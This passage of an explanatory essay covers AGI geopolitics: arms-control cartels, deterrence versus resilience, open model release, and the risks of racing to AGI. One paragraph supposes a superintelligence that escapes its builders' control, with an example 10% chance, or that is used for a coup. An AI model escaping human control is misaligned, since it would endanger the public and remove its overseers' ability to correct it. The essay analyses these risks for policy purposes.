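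Political choices can make weapons easier to tell apart from civilian technology. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites. The armed forces then moved their missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while civilian rockets stayed above ground. Companies might also have reasons to cooperate with arms control. American chemical firms joined the system set up by the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

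The cartel would make governments less likely to mistake a commercial project for a weapon, and would leave more room for later deals. It would do little if AGI really were decisive. Vaynman and Volpe say their plan works only if no country can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings limited gains, the rules don't expose company secrets, and the first state with AGI can't eliminate its rivals. So the cartel can begin only if the argument's first premise is already false.

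Auditors could identify a military system by its watermark, but they couldn't assume that a system without one was civilian, because a cheat would leave it out. They would have to inspect systems that members said were harmless, which would again risk exposing secrets. Countries outside the cartel would also face stricter rules than its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of the models for the plan, kept India out of sensitive nuclear trade until 2008, but India built nuclear weapons anyway. A nuclear-armed country excluded from the AI cartel might decide that the leading powers were uniting against it.

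### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr objects that MAIM makes striking first the basis of stability, whereas Cold War deterrence relied on being able to strike back. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and, most importantly, make its society much harder to damage.

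If both countries became resilient, a rival's AGI would be easier to resist and an attack on AI would achieve less, which would weaken the first and fourth premises. The main practical advantage is that a government can do much of this, such as backing up its power grid and securing its hospitals' computers, without a treaty or inspectors. These measures also help against criminals and terrorists.

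Investing to stay level in AI is hard to distinguish from racing. China might see an American effort to avoid falling behind as an attempt to get further ahead. Efforts to make a country more resilient can also worry a rival if they seem meant to help it withstand retaliation after striking first.

Mazarr's plan depends on AI arriving gradually. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, reaching some fields long before others, so that no country could gain total dominance all at once. He thinks subjects such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for intelligence alone to master quickly. Progress in 2026 was uneven in the way he expects, with AI solving famous mathematical problems but still struggling to automate office work, though the speed of that progress fits his view less well. If a takeoff lasted only a few months, neither country would have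 time to rebuild its power grid.

### Giving the models away

Companies could also release their best models for anyone to download. If every country had the same AGI, no owner could use a monopoly on it to dominate the rest, and nobody would need to believe an owner's promises. Other countries could run a released model to check that it was as good as its maker said, but they couldn't check whether the company had kept a better one.

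Even if AGI models were released openly, countries with more chips would have an advantage. If two countries had the same AGI but one had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies. It could also use them to build the next model, which it might not release. Open release would therefore remove much of the advantage of inventing AGI first, but less of the advantage of being rich.

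AGI would also help people who want to kill on a large scale. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries more about AGI helping small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons than about its effect on the nuclear balance. Barnett and Scher expect companies to release highly capable models openly if governments keep regulation light, and they rate the risk of misuse on that path as high. They doubt that better defences would solve the problem, because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to make than to stop.

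Openly releasing an AGI model makes a war to stop one country's AGI less likely, but it gives many more people the means to cause a crisis, and nobody could recall the model afterwards. Terrorism can start a war between states. American forces began bombing Afghanistan, whose government was sheltering al-Qaeda, less than a month after the group attacked the United States in September 2001. If someone used the model to engineer a disease, the victims might not know who had made it and could blame a rival government.

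### Would a quick victory be safer?

Aschenbrenner and others think the United States should aim for a commanding lead. A far weaker rival might see no point in fighting, and the leader could use the extra time to make its AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* sets out further arguments for speed before rejecting them. One is that AGI could cure diseases and raise living standards sooner, and another is that safety researchers may need very capable models to study. Kreps also argues for a faster race, but on the basis of openness rather than a large lead.

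The danger of war comes while a rival can see that it is losing and can still act. Once it is helpless, it may have little reason to start one. Katzke and Futerman argue that this undermines the plan to use a large lead for safety, because the rival has hope of winning only in a close race, which leaves the leader no time to spare.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma over spying. If a rival steals the leading state's AI technology, the lead shrinks, but security good enough to prevent theft removes one of the rival's alternatives to war. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were falling behind regularly took direct military action. The players risked nothing by attacking, so the game is better evidence that people find the case for attacking persuasive than that real governments would act on it.

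Winning an AI race could also endanger the winner. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own country if nobody could control it, or if the few people in charge of it used it to stage a coup. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cared only about national survival would build the superintelligence, even though doing so might destroy humanity. By this reasoning, an agreement would be useful if it cut the 20% to less than 10%, even if it couldn't guarantee that China would never cheat.

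*Against racing to AGI* adds that safety research loses much of its value if nobody can stop development. Finding a dangerous ability in a test doesn't help if the company feels it has to release the model anyway. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. Faster computers also don't speed up lawmaking or agreements between rival governments to the same degree.

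People who favour racing can reply that China may race whatever the United States does. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, answers that no government is certain its rival will do this. That is reasonable given how little evidence there is of a Chinese dash for AGI, but the paper doesn't address the hardest case, which is what a country should do if it is certain.

The present path may also give way to a more dangerous one. Barnett and Scher expect governments to get more involved in AI as it becomes important to their economies and armed forces. If the United States merged its leading AI companies into a secret national project, China would have a clearer reason to fear domination and more obvious targets to attack. Governments have more options for avoiding this before such a project begins than after a rival has started its own in response.
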